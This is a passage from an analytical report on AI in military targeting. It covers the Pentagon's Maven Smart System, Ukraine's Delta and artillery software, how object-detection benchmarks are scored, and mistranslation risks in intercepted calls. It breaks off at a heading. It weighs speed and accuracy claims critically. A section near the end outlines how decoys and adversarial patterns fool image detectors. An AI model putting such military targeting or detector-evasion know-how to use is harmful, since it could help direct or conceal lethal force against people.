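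The contracts have grown quickly. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year Army contract worth $480 million for a prototype of the platform, according to Thropp (2024). Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the platform was meant to reach thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations. By May 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion. A ceiling is the most the government may order, not the amount Palantir has received. CSIS notes that the Pentagon added work on the Maven Smart System to that contract only in the autumn.

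The Pentagon asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2027 to extend access to the platform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). CSIS puts the figure at $2.3 billion, but this also covers the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management system.

Allies are also buying the Maven Smart System. NATO completed its purchase on 25 March 2025 for the command that runs the alliance's operations, and planned to start using the system within 30 days, according to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract in November 2026. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the contract's value at $300 million.

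A senior Pentagon official told a conference that more than 100,000 American personnel were using the Maven Smart System by September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He attributed the increase to demand during the war with Iran. The Marine Corps expanded its licences again on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

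Not all of the platform's 100,000 users choose targets. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that the platform now also handles data on logistics, supply chains, unit readiness and budgets. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In his testimony, Stanley gave the example of the American command in Europe, which is using a version of the platform to replace its old shared map of forces and events.

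### Speed without error rates

Official figures on speed are plentiful but hard to compare. In his testimony, Stanley credited the platform and a companion data system with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A page later, he said the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. Both claims could be true, because detecting an object and coordinating a whole command's strikes are different tasks, but he defined neither measure. He also reported a fourfold increase in users without giving a starting point. The starting point cannot be the January figure of 50,000, because the total had only about doubled by September.

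He told Congress that advanced AI can sift through large datasets faster than any analyst working alone, and "often more accurately", but he gave no error rate for people or machines. He argued that the war had shown that the technology worked, and that the only remaining question was how to extend it to three million users. He cited as evidence the number of targets struck, the time saved and the growth in use. In the statement, he did not mention the strike on the school in Minab, which had happened less than three months earlier.

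Palantir has even less reason to publish its failures, since it is selling the product. The Pentagon has a legitimate reason for secrecy, because an enemy could use a table of how often its models miss launchers under trees or in snow to decide where to park them. It could still publish an overall rate of mistaken nominations, or give the details to an outside inspector. The two inspector general reports cited in the CSET study dealt with contract management and the cybersecurity of a network that developers used. Neither was meant to test whether the software found the right things.

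The Pentagon probably has much of the missing evidence. According to Probasco, the project hired the company MORSE to test the algorithms continuously during development. In his March 2026 memo, Feinberg also promised rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for the platform's performance, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ArcaMax. In November the Pentagon renamed the AI office the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its officials' names from its website. When DefenseScoop asked who was now in charge of the Maven Smart System, spokespeople declined to confirm a name.

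## Field reports: Ukraine's targeting software

Ukrainian officers show their targeting software to reporters, its developers give interviews, and the Ministry of Defence publishes monthly totals of hits. Outsiders therefore know more about the software's daily use than about Maven's, though much of this information comes from people with a reason to praise it.

Unlike in the drone campaigns, most targets in Ukraine are vehicles, guns and soldiers near the front. A howitzer in a tree line is easier to recognise as military than a man with a phone, but it may move within minutes. Ukraine's first tools were built to pass on coordinates quickly, and machine learning came later.

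### From an observer's report to a gun

GIS Arta is a program that assigns artillery targets to guns. New America's *How Ukraine's “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) traces it to Yaroslav Sherstyuk, an artillery officer and self-taught programmer. In 2013 he wrote a ballistic calculator, which uses the range and the weather to work out how to aim a gun, and GIS Arta developed from that calculator.

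When a drone crew sees a Russian howitzer, someone enters its position on a phone or tablet, and the howitzer appears on a shared map. Forward observers, satellite images and radars that trace incoming shells can also supply positions. Gun crews mark themselves as available. When a user selects the howitzer, the program highlights the batteries within range and takes account of which munitions suit the target. It might assign soldiers in the open to a mortar team and a vehicle to heavier guns. The crews receive the fire mission, shoot and move before Russian guns can fire back. Guns in different places can fire at the same target, so they do not have to stand together and present one large target.

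The software combines digital mapping, messaging and a matching calculation. Published descriptions don't mention a model trained to recognise targets, and the person who reports a howitzer has already decided what it is. The map also shows schools and hospitals in different colours if someone has entered them.

Kropyva ("nettle") does a similar job. The volunteer group Army SOS developed it for Android tablets after 2014. According to *ARTILLERY PARADOX*, a press article on Ukrainian gunnery, the software maps targets, calculates fire missions and uses drone observations to work out how far the gunner should adjust the aim.

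### The one-minute claim

The best-known claim about GIS Arta is that it cut the delay before firing from about 20 minutes to about one. The Times of London published a version on 14 May 2022, days after Ukrainian artillery destroyed a Russian force crossing the Siverskyi Donets river. Kim's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program*, a Korean summary of that report, gives the new time as one to two minutes. It quotes two of the program's developers, one of whom is also an owner, but does not identify a unit, a number of missions or anyone who timed them. The owner confirmed that GIS Arta had assigned targets in the river battle, but would not say that it was the only system in use.

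Other writers soon gave the 20 minutes different meanings. Isegoria's blog post *No Western artillery system is as capable* describes it as the time a crew typically needs to program coordinates into a gun and fire. Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”* quotes a NATO official who said German and Dutch crews need that long to prepare a particular howitzer. A trade magazine's *UKRAINE CONFLICT* reported only that "some" response times had fallen that far.

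Similar claims exist for the other programs. The military historian Fontanellaz, in *….and now something entirely different…*, gives figures for Kropyva without a source. A deputy defence minister gave one estimate for Delta, Ukraine's main battlefield system, in Business Insider's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking*. A battalion chief of staff gave another to the New York Times reporters Méheut and Konovalova (2026) in *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*.

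| Source | Software | What the clock covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | GIS Arta | Receiving a location to starting the attack | 20 minutes | 1–2 minutes |
| New America | GIS Arta | Acquiring a target to fire mission | not given | 30–45 seconds at best |
| Euromaidan Press | unnamed | Preparing a PzH 2000 howitzer to fire | 20 minutes (German and Dutch crews) | 50 seconds |
| Fontanellaz | Kropyva | Engaging an unplanned target | about 3 minutes | 1 minute |
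| Business Insider | Delta | Detecting a target to passing on its data | up to 72 hours | minutes |
| Méheut and Konovalova | Delta | Reporting a position to the first artillery rounds | at least 20 minutes | 3–5 minutes |

Each of these figures could be true of some unit on some day, but they cannot all describe the same improvement, since their starting points range from three minutes to three days. The chief of staff's figure is the most useful because he uses the software and specified the interval he was timing. It is still one officer's recollection, and his battalion probably gained more drones and better internet connections over the same period. His three to five minutes is also slower than the famous figure. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* applied his figure to drone strikes, although he had been talking about artillery.

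### Delta's shared map

Delta came from Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that began flying reconnaissance drones in eastern Ukraine in 2014. Its drones found targets, but the information passed through a chain of radio calls, and the targets had often gone by the time the guns could fire. So the volunteers built a shared digital map. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder, told Méheut and Konovalova that NATO paid for the work and that the Ukrainian army resisted it for years.

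After Russia invaded in 2022, Honchar used Delta in Kyiv to combine military intelligence with tips from civilians who saw tanks pass their houses. That autumn The Japan Times (2022) described its use in the south, where soldiers, officials and vetted bystanders could add sightings. The Ministry of Defence took Delta over in 2023 and ordered its use at all levels of the armed forces in August 2025. Janes reported that the defence minister said it would become the only source for all data exchange. But units still build their own tools. In June 2026 the 7th Rapid Response Corps announced a separate artillery command system in *“Prometheus” brings firepower* (2026).

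Delta draws on drones, satellites, fixed cameras, other sensors, radio intercepts and reconnaissance troops. According to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a late 2024 study, each object on the map carries a classification, an image and the identity of whoever reported it, so users can ask that person questions. Nobody deletes old entries. One officer showed Méheut and Konovalova a Russian howitzer's record, which listed the date of the first sighting, the number of attacks on it and the units responsible. With this record, the next crew could avoid wasting ammunition on a gun already out of action.

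This history could help readers avoid mistaking an old sighting for a current one, since both look equally convincing on a map. Faster messaging makes that error worse. But the history helps only if crews keep adding to it and readers check the date.

CSIS reported that troops entered more than 600,000 enemy objects a month in 2024. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026), in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, reported more than 8 million new objects a month. The newer figure may include things other than enemy positions, so it does not mean Ukraine finds 13 times as many targets.

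### Automatic detection from drone video

Delta uses machine learning mainly to analyze drone video. Vezha ("tower") brings live drone feeds into Delta, and a platform called Avengers searches them for military equipment. James Andreasen, an American Army warrant officer who spent six months with the command that assists Ukraine, described the process for the Modern War Institute at West Point. An operator may have 30 feeds open when an alert appears beside one of them. A person looks at the object, labels it as precisely as the image allows ("howitzer", "car" or just "unknown") and publishes it to the map, where any unit in range can see it. A local commander often already has the authority to attack without approval from a distant headquarters.

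Andreasen does not report how long reviewers look at each alert or how many they reject. Those two numbers would show whether the review catches mistakes.

The ministry's main performance figure is also incomplete. According to Andreasen, the ministry reports that Avengers identifies 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, taking about 2.2 seconds for each. That would be its recall, meaning it would miss three in ten. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) calls the same number "accuracy", which could instead mean the share of flags that are correct. Neither account gives the number of false alarms. CSIS adds that Avengers can find camouflaged equipment and tell decoys from real targets, but cites no test.

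Other parts of the system use AI too. Some drones draw boxes around likely targets on the pilot's display, and some can keep tracking a target in the last seconds of flight after a person has chosen it. Andreasen found that experienced pilots frequently prefer to fly those seconds by hand because they hit more often that way. Soldiers also use ordinary chatbots to translate documents and draft reports, and the ministry has built an assistant called SPECTR that commanders will soon test for planning attacks. According to Andreasen, weapons that search for, select and attack targets entirely on their own remain uncommon. Most of the time savings that officers describe come from the map and the messages.

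Ukraine trains its detectors on millions of hours of battlefield video, and Frag Out! Magazine reports that the ministry guards such data as one of the country's greatest advantages in military AI. However, Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that an agreement Britain and Ukraine signed on 24 August 2026 will let Britain train models on the Avengers database. A model trained on Russian tanks in Ukrainian fields may do worse elsewhere, but few other countries have comparable footage of a large war.

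### Points for verified hits

Delta is also used to score drone units' strikes under a programme called ePoints. Units submit their strikes for confirmation, and the ministry rewards the most successful teams. The ministry counted 105,798 confirmed hits in January 2026 and 200,218 in June. These include soldiers, vehicles, weapons, shelters and Russian drones shot down, so much of the increase could come from downing cheap drones rather than hitting guns or tanks.

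This is much better evidence than the truck counts from the Ho Chi Minh Trail, because attack drones usually film what they hit. But, as with the trucks, a hit does not always destroy the target, and reports do not always make the difference clear. In August 2025 the defence minister put Delta's total at more than 2,000 targets a day. Janes wrote that Ukraine used the system to destroy them, while Euromaidan Press, in *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025), wrote only that it supported targeting against them. Two months later, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 130,000 targets "destroyed or damaged", which is about the same daily rate.

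The ministry's totals are also hard to reconcile. It reports 820,000 records of engagement results over the year to June 2026. If the monthly count never fell between January and June, there were at least 729,000 hits in those six months, and the 130,000 from the previous autumn bring the total to at least 859,000. One record may cover several hits, but the ministry does not explain this.

Points give crews a reason to film their strikes carefully, but also to claim as much as the reviewers will accept, and perhaps to choose high-scoring targets over ones that matter more to nearby infantry. The ministry has not published how many claims it rejects.

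### Palantir and American intelligence

Foreign companies and governments contribute to Ukraine's targeting. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine employs AI to strike Russian positions* (2022) reports that in December 2022 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius described Ukrainian officers planning strikes with Palantir's software. He called the software a big reason why "David is beating Goliath". Grylls (2024), in *UKRAINE'S SECRET WEAPON*, reported that President Zelensky had invited the company's executives to his bunker in summer 2022 to propose closer cooperation. Neither account isolates what Palantir's software added to tools Ukraine already had.

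The American contribution is better documented. In 2022 the Pentagon sent more than 300 staff from the XVIII Airborne Corps to Wiesbaden, Germany. The corps was the headquarters that had developed Maven's targeting role. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study, describes a centre in Wiesbaden where American and allied officers listed priority targets and passed on Russian positions. They called the targets "points of interest" because they worried about seeming to take part in the war, according to the Deccan Herald's summary of a New York Times investigation.

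In the first weeks of the war, intelligence reached Ukraine 30 minutes to an hour after American agencies received it. With that delay, saving 19 minutes at the gun helps much less against a moving target. American policy in 2022 also ruled out helping with strikes inside Russia or sharing the locations of senior Russian leaders. Jones concludes that the United States became part of Ukraine's kill chain but could not always control how Ukraine used what it received.

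The limits have since loosened. By August 2026 Ukraine was using American intelligence to plan strikes on military sites and energy infrastructure in Russia, according to 24 Канал's *США передають Україні розвіддані для ударів по Росії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Atlantic. But Ukraine cannot count on receiving this intelligence. The United States briefly suspended it in March 2025, according to Euronews' *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026). In October 2026 the United States threatened to suspend it again unless Ukraine stopped hitting oil refineries, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. threatens to halt intelligence sharing if Ukraine continues striking Russian refineries* (2026). President Trump said that month that the sharing continued.

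### Russian tools and attacks on the network

Russia had the faster artillery in 2014 and 2015. Fontanellaz writes that Russian drones, jammers and batteries could bring fire on a Ukrainian unit within 15 minutes of finding it, and Ukraine built Kropyva in response. Russia's own Planshet-A links battery commanders and individual guns through portable computers. In Al Defaiya's *Russian Artillery to Become Smarter* (2020), Planshet-A's maker claims that a command post can set up in six to nine minutes at an unprepared position. New America reports that Russian troops plan attacks with AlpineQuest, a commercial navigation app, and locate Ukrainian guns by recording their sound on several smartphones. The CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar told the New York Times that a Russian equivalent of Delta is in development.

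Russia also attacks the Ukrainian systems. Its hackers disabled satellite terminals at the start of the invasion, and Ukraine switched to SpaceX's Starlink. Delta's servers are abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles, so units at the front depend on an internet link. Raufoglu's *Uncertainty Over US Intelligence To Ukraine As Russia Pounds Kyiv* (October 2026) mentions battlefield reports that Starlink had slowed. Jamming also cuts drones off from their pilots and from satellite navigation, so fewer sightings reach the map.

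An enemy that hacked a targeting app could use it against its users. *Eine App für die Artillerie?* (2016), from the German military blog Augen geradeaus!, reported the security company CrowdStrike's claim that Russian military intelligence had used an infected Android app to find Ukrainian howitzers. Others later disputed the claim, and Fontanellaz saw no lasting success in Russian attempts to hack Kropyva. Ukraine can now wipe lost devices remotely, but someone with a valid account could still add a false position, and decoys can put false positions on the map without any hacking.

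### No comparison units

Supporters credit Delta with helping to nearly halt Russian advances. Drones, mines and Russian losses could also explain much of the slowdown, and no published study compares similar Ukrainian units with and without the software. Such a comparison became harder after August 2025, when the ministry ordered every level of the armed forces to use Delta. Even the Ukrainian academic review *Current State of Automated Fire Control Systems for Artillery Systems* (Rubel and Hrytsiuk, 2025) rates the accuracy of Kropyva and Delta in words such as "high" and gives no measured response times.

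Exercises come closest to testing Delta's effect. In Estonia in 2025, Ukrainian drone units using Delta devastated NATO formations in simulations. Andreasen describes a rotation in Germany in which a Ukrainian force about the size of a platoon stopped an American armoured brigade. But the Ukrainians also had years of combat experience, specialist drone crews and commanders used to acting without permission. Swapping the software between the two sides would have shown how much of the advantage came from Delta.

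Andreasen wants the US Army to buy Delta and to test it with decoys, outdated positions, conflicting labels and broken connections. He proposes timing how long units take from detecting a target to making a correct decision about it. None of the published Ukrainian times show whether the decision was correct.

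## Performance tests: finding military targets in aerial and satellite images

Image-recognition software can fail by missing a real tank or by flagging something that is not one. Ukraine's 70 percent figure for Avengers appears to account only for misses. Academic researchers measure both errors on public collections of aerial and satellite images in which people have marked the objects. Armed forces publish much less about their own software, and much of what outsiders know comes from interviews.

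### From labelled images to boxes

A detector is usually a neural network that takes in an image and draws boxes around the kinds of objects it has learned to recognise. Each box has a class, such as "ship", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. During training, the network draws boxes on images that people have already labelled. A training program measures how far these boxes are from the human ones and slightly adjusts the network's internal values to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the network can also find objects in images it was not trained on.

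Satellite scenes are usually too large to process whole. Hurt, Bajkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks*, cut scenes of up to 4,000 by 4,000 pixels into overlapping tiles of 512 by 512. In use, the software discards detection boxes that score below a threshold and shows analysts the rest. Analysts can read a score of 0.9 as a 90 percent chance that a box is right only if someone has checked the scores against known results on similar images.

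Detectors trained on poorly labelled images perform poorly. The Pentagon first had volunteers from the armed services label Maven's images. The journalist Katrina Manson told The Wire China that their work was inconsistent and that some became so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. Commercial firms then took over, with mixed results. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book on Maven, estimates that training one algorithm takes perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images.

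### How researchers score the boxes

A detector's box counts as correct only if it has the right class and overlaps enough with the box a person drew. Researchers measure overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and the loosest common standard is 0.5. Suppose a car's true box is 10 pixels square, and the detector's box is the same size but two pixels too far right and two too low. The boxes share 64 pixels and together cover 136, which gives 0.47, so the detection fails. The same two-pixel error on a box 100 pixels square gives 0.92.

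In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, a predicted box that is off by two pixels is only 60 centimetres out of place on the ground. An analyst searching for vehicles would still find that box useful, so benchmark scores for small objects can understate how useful a detector is.

Once researchers know which boxes are correct, they can calculate recall, the share of real targets the detector finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. If the images contain 100 trucks and the detector flags 80 objects, 60 of them trucks, its recall is 60 percent and its precision is 75 percent. Lowering the score threshold usually raises both recall and the share of flags that are wrong.

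The standard benchmark score is average precision. *MKSNet* (2025), a paper on detecting small objects, defines it as the area under a curve that plots the share of flags that are correct against recall, the share of objects found, over all thresholds. Researchers average the result over all classes of object and report it either at the loose overlap of 0.5 or as an average over ten overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. A score of 60 percent therefore does not mean that 60 percent of the flags are right or that the detector finds 60 percent of the objects.

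### A hundred launchers in a million tiles

Suppose an army is searching for 100 missile launchers in an area that its software has divided into a million tiles, with at most one launcher in each. The detector has a recall of 90 percent, so it finds 90 launchers and misses 10. It also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 empty tiles, or about 1,000 in total. An analyst therefore receives about 1,090 flags, of which about 8 percent are correct. Checking them all at 30 seconds each takes about nine hours.

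The army could raise the score threshold or search only the tiles near roads. The table assumes that all the launchers are near roads and that a higher threshold cuts recall to 60 percent and false alarms to one in 10,000.

| Search | Launchers found | False alarms | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tiles, original threshold | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| All tiles, higher threshold | 60 | about 100 | 38% |
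| 10,000 tiles near roads, original threshold | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Narrowing the search helps most here, but it risks missing targets outside the search area. Igloo White took the same risk, since its sensors covered only the roads the Americans knew about. Accuracy is also a poor measure for this job, because software that flagged nothing in this example would still classify about 99.99 percent of the tiles correctly.

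### Results on public benchmarks

DOTA and xView are two of the most widely used public datasets. The original DOTA has 188,282 objects in 15 classes, including planes, ships, harbours and tennis courts. xView has more than a million objects in 60 classes. Hurt and colleagues trained 11 detectors on each of these and on RarePlanes, a smaller set of civilian and military aircraft. In *RiO-DETRv2* (October 2026), Hu, He and colleagues compared fast detectors on DOTA and on AI-TOD-R, whose objects average under 11 pixels across. *Adaptive Slicing-Assisted Hyper Inference for Enhanced Small Object Detection in High-Resolution Imagery* (2026) used xView to test a better way of cutting up large images.

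| Dataset | Source | Best score, loose overlap | Best score, averaged over overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA | Hu and colleagues | 81.8% | 54.1% |
| RarePlanes | Hurt and colleagues | 73.7% | 59.0% |
| DOTA | Hurt and colleagues | 67.3% | 38.6% |
| AI-TOD-R | Hu and colleagues | 59.2% | 21.0% |
| xView | *Adaptive Slicing-Assisted Hyper Inference for Enhanced Small Object Detection in High-Resolution Imagery* | 22.7% | 17.5% |
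| xView | Hurt and colleagues | 19.7% | 9.4% |

The two DOTA results differ partly because the researchers used different versions of the data and different kinds of bounding box, so the gap does not measure a year's progress.

The xView scores are very low partly because many of the objects are small and crowded together, and some classes have fewer than 1,000 examples. The scores do not mean that four flags in five are wrong. Each class counts equally in the average, so failing on a rare vehicle lowers the score as much as failing on ordinary cars. This equal weighting suits military use, where the rare vehicle may be the one that matters. Hurt and colleagues also expected their models to struggle with the military aircraft in RarePlanes because the dataset contains few of them.

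On RarePlanes, a model called CO-DETR missed very few objects. Its average recall at the loose overlap threshold was 97.6 percent, far above any other model's. Another model still had higher average precision, probably because CO-DETR raised more false alarms.

### Changes of terrain, weather and sensor

Benchmark scores usually come from test images that resemble the training images. In *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025) measured how detectors perform when the two differ. They sorted xView images into tropical, dry and temperate zones, kept 16 classes that appear in all three, and trained six detectors on one zone at a time. Detectors trained on another zone scored between 7 and 56 percent lower than those trained on the test zone. The best detector scored 13.1 percent in the temperate zone when trained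 there, but 7.1 percent when trained on another zone. Training on both of the other zones raised its score to 9.3 percent.

Factors other than terrain also reduce performance. *Training Domain-invariant Object Detector Faster with Feature Replay and Slow Learner* (2021) reviews earlier work in which models did worse on images taken at a slant, and on images from a new region with different colours, even when the same satellite took them. The effect of weather is hard to isolate in real photographs because other conditions usually change too, so *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial scenes under six sets of weather conditions.

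*LEVIRDet* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that broader training helps. The researchers assembled 2.56 million labelled objects from many satellites, aircraft and map services, including 45 types of aircraft, 13 of vehicle and 71 of ship. Annotators used the most specific label that the image could support, so a blurred vessel might be labelled only "ship". A detector trained on this collection averaged 80.6 percent on nine other benchmarks without further training. The strongest competing method, which had been trained on each benchmark, averaged 75.5 percent. Only three of the nine benchmarks shared image sources with the collection.

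This is a large improvement, so older results are a poor guide to how well the best detectors work in a new place. Detectors still need examples of the target, however. *Earth AI* (2025), from Google, tested a detector that had not trained on DOTA and received only the names of the classes. It scored 31.8 percent on that dataset, well below the best detectors trained on it. An army would face a similar problem in detecting a vehicle that it has never photographed.

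Maven had the same problem in the field. According to *Point, click, destroy*, its models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where the background was jungle instead of dusty ground. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent in Ukraine in 2022. The models failed on snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage.

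American staff then gathered satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the models. Scores began to recover. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson described some of this retraining as happening overnight. Collecting the images took longer. This delay matters most at the start of a war, when an army has the fewest images of its enemy.

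### The Pentagon's 60 and 84 percent

The first public accuracy figure for Maven was about 80 percent. Maven's video algorithm reached it when identifying people, vehicles and types of building, a week into combat trials that began in December 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

Bloomberg published the best-known figures in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts in the XVIII Airborne Corps. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures describe old models, and the human figure comes from only one unit. Manson found that Maven's staff had long struggled to judge their algorithms because they had no baseline for human performance. The staff also pointed out that software can scan far more ground than analysts can. An analyst who recognises 84 percent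 of the tanks in a small set of images may still find fewer tanks than a program that recognises 60 percent of them across a whole province.

In 2026 some writers derived a rate of bad targeting from the 60 percent figure. Developments Today presented the figure as Maven's accuracy in the Iran campaign and concluded that roughly two in five of the system's targets contained serious errors. The article repeats three numbers, 60, 84 and 30, that Bloomberg had published two years before the war.

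Even for the models of 2024, a 60 percent recognition rate would not mean that 40 percent of strikes are wrong. If a detector recognises 60 of 100 tanks, it has failed on the other 40, but a tank that nobody notices does not lead to a strike, and a tank mislabelled as a truck is still a military vehicle. The figure also leaves out false alarms, and a detector that finds those 60 tanks could raise none or 600. People then reject some nominations, while other targets come from databases and intercepted messages without any image detector. The rate of wrong strikes could be much lower than 40 percent, or higher if the old database records are bad enough.

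No newer official figure of this kind seems to be public. NGA, which runs Maven's computer vision, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the models have "high accuracy", a phrase too vague to show how well they perform. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* describes an accreditation scheme that covers the accuracy and reliability of such models. By May 2026 NGA was inviting companies into a 90-day validation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Publishing the pass marks would be informative even without the results.

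Manson's more recent reporting describes mixed results. One model recognised a Chinese destroyer well enough that officials demonstrated the model to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But she told The Wire China that accuracy at sea was still lower than anyone would want, and that a drop of spray on a boat's only camera could interrupt tracking. She told Bateman that attempts to put target recognition on drones had not succeeded, partly because the software was hard to fit to so many different aircraft.

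### Camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns

In war, camouflage hides the features that a detector relies on, but most objects in public benchmarks are not camouflaged. A net breaks up the outline of a howitzer, and trees may hide all but a few pixels of its barrel. Crews also change their vehicles. Russian soldiers welded cages over their tanks to protect them from drones, giving the tanks an outline that older training images did not contain.

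A decoy can fool a detector that is working as its developers intended. An inflatable launcher, for example, may have the shape and shadow of a real one. In the search near roads, the detector produced about 100 flags, of which 90 were right. If the enemy adds 200 decoys that are flagged as often as real launchers, the total rises to about 280 flags, of which 32 percent are right. An analyst will also find decoys harder to dismiss than a shed mistaken for a launcher. Heat, radar and tyre tracks can reveal a cheap decoy, although its makers can add heaters and metal reflectors.

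Adversarial patterns exploit the detector itself. An attacker with a copy of the detector calculates which changes to an image would most lower the detector's confidence, prints them as a pattern and lays it over the vehicle. Without a copy, the attacker can design the pattern against a similar public model, but it may not work on the real one. The pattern also has to work from different angles and in different light. A seven-metre tank is only about 23 pixels long in a 30-centimetre satellite image, so fine detail in the pattern is lost. A person might easily notice a tank covered in strange blocks of colour, but nobody may look at that image tile if the detector does not flag it.

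Retraining on captured decoys or known patterns helps until the enemy changes them. A benchmark with fixed images cannot measure how quickly each side adapts.

### Comparing old and new images

Change detection compares two images of the same place. *A High-Level Survey of Optical Remote Sensing* (2026) lists separate datasets for it. The software lines the images up, then marks what differs, and a trained model is meant to separate new construction from shadows, crops and parked cars. If the images are a pixel or two out of line, the edge of every roof can look like a change. Most real changes have no military importance either, so analysts get a large number of flags to check, as in the launcher search.

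Comparing images might still catch an outdated target file. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which found that the school building in Minab stood inside a naval compound's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Software could have flagged the wall, but someone would still have had to find out what the building was being used for.

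### Recognition and lawful status

Benchmarks test whether a label fits what is visible, but a target's legal status depends largely on who is using it and for what. A detector that labelled the Minab school "building", for example, would have been correct. Similarly, of two trucks that look identical, one may carry shells and the other flour. Frank Whitworth, the NGA's director, told Defense One (2025) that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of data in addition to imagery.

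How much error a commander can tolerate also depends on how many civilians are in the area. Manson told Bateman that some military planners would accept cruder recognition at sea, once civilian ships had had time to leave a declared zone, because they would treat almost anything left as hostile. In a city, most vehicles and buildings are still civilian after the fighting starts.

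## Language models and speech analysis in intelligence and targeting

Intelligence services use intercepted calls and messages to look for what an aerial image may not show, such as who is driving a truck and why. They collect more of these than their linguists can review, so software does much of the initial processing. Speech-recognition programs turn calls into text, and language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, can translate, search and summarise it.

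### One word in an intercepted call

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, is the fullest public account of such software in a war. The reporters reviewed internal company records and interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army. One, an intelligence officer, described an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade.

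A shopkeeper in Gaza might use that word on the phone to tell his cousin that a payment is late. The first program converts the sound into Arabic text by choosing the words that best fit the audio and the context. A bad line, two people talking at once or an unfamiliar dialect can make it choose the wrong word. It can also add words that nobody said. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its model for transcribing and translating speech, can invent text in this way, including violent rhetoric. Invented text can be as fluent as real speech, so someone who reads only the transcript may have no reason to suspect it.

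In this example the transcript is correct, and the problem arises when a second program translates it into Hebrew. The program has to pick one meaning of the ambiguous Arabic, and it picks "grip". The Hebrew is unambiguous, so only someone who checks the Arabic can tell that another meaning was possible.

The system also has to establish who was speaking. The phone number is the easiest clue, but the Takhar strike showed that the person holding a phone is not always the person analysts think it is. Software can also compare the voice with stored recordings and produce a similarity score, but someone has to decide how high a score is enough to count as a match. If the shopkeeper had borrowed his neighbour's phone, the remark about the grip might end up in the neighbour's file.

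An analyst who searches for weapons vocabulary now finds the call. A language model might summarize ten minutes of family talk as one line about a delayed launcher part, and another program might attach that line to the shopkeeper's profile and to an address he mentioned. The translator's error would make the file wrong even if every later program worked as intended.

In one case, a machine mistranslated a word, and the person verifying the translation did not catch the mistake at first. An officer told the Associated Press that he happened to be there and noticed it. Otherwise, people talking about payments could have ended up on target lists.

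People talk about money far more often than about grenade launchers, so even good translation software is risky if it sometimes confuses the two. Suppose 10,000 calls mention a payment and 10 mention a launcher's grip. If the software mistranslates only 2 percent of the payments as "grip", a search for that word returns 200 calls about money and at most 10 about launchers.

The Israeli military requires an Arabic-speaking officer to review any translated conversation used to identify a target. That is the right place for a check, provided the officer listens to the call, but a reviewer in a hurry might not listen. According to the Associated Press, a person's profile lists each call's time and the names and numbers of those on it, but hearing the audio or seeing the translated transcript takes an extra step.

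The same officer found a spreadsheet titled "finals" attached to several people's profiles. It listed at least 1,000 students taking exams in one area of Gaza, and it was the only incriminating evidence in those profiles. He said that if he had not caught the mistake, the system could have wrongly flagged the students as potential militants. Anyone who opened the spreadsheet and read Arabic could have seen what it was. He worried that officers younger than 20, under pressure to find targets quickly, would jump to conclusions.

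These are one man's recollections of errors he caught. They show how a mistake can get into a file, but he could not know how many other mistakes went uncaught.

### Translation on commercial cloud services

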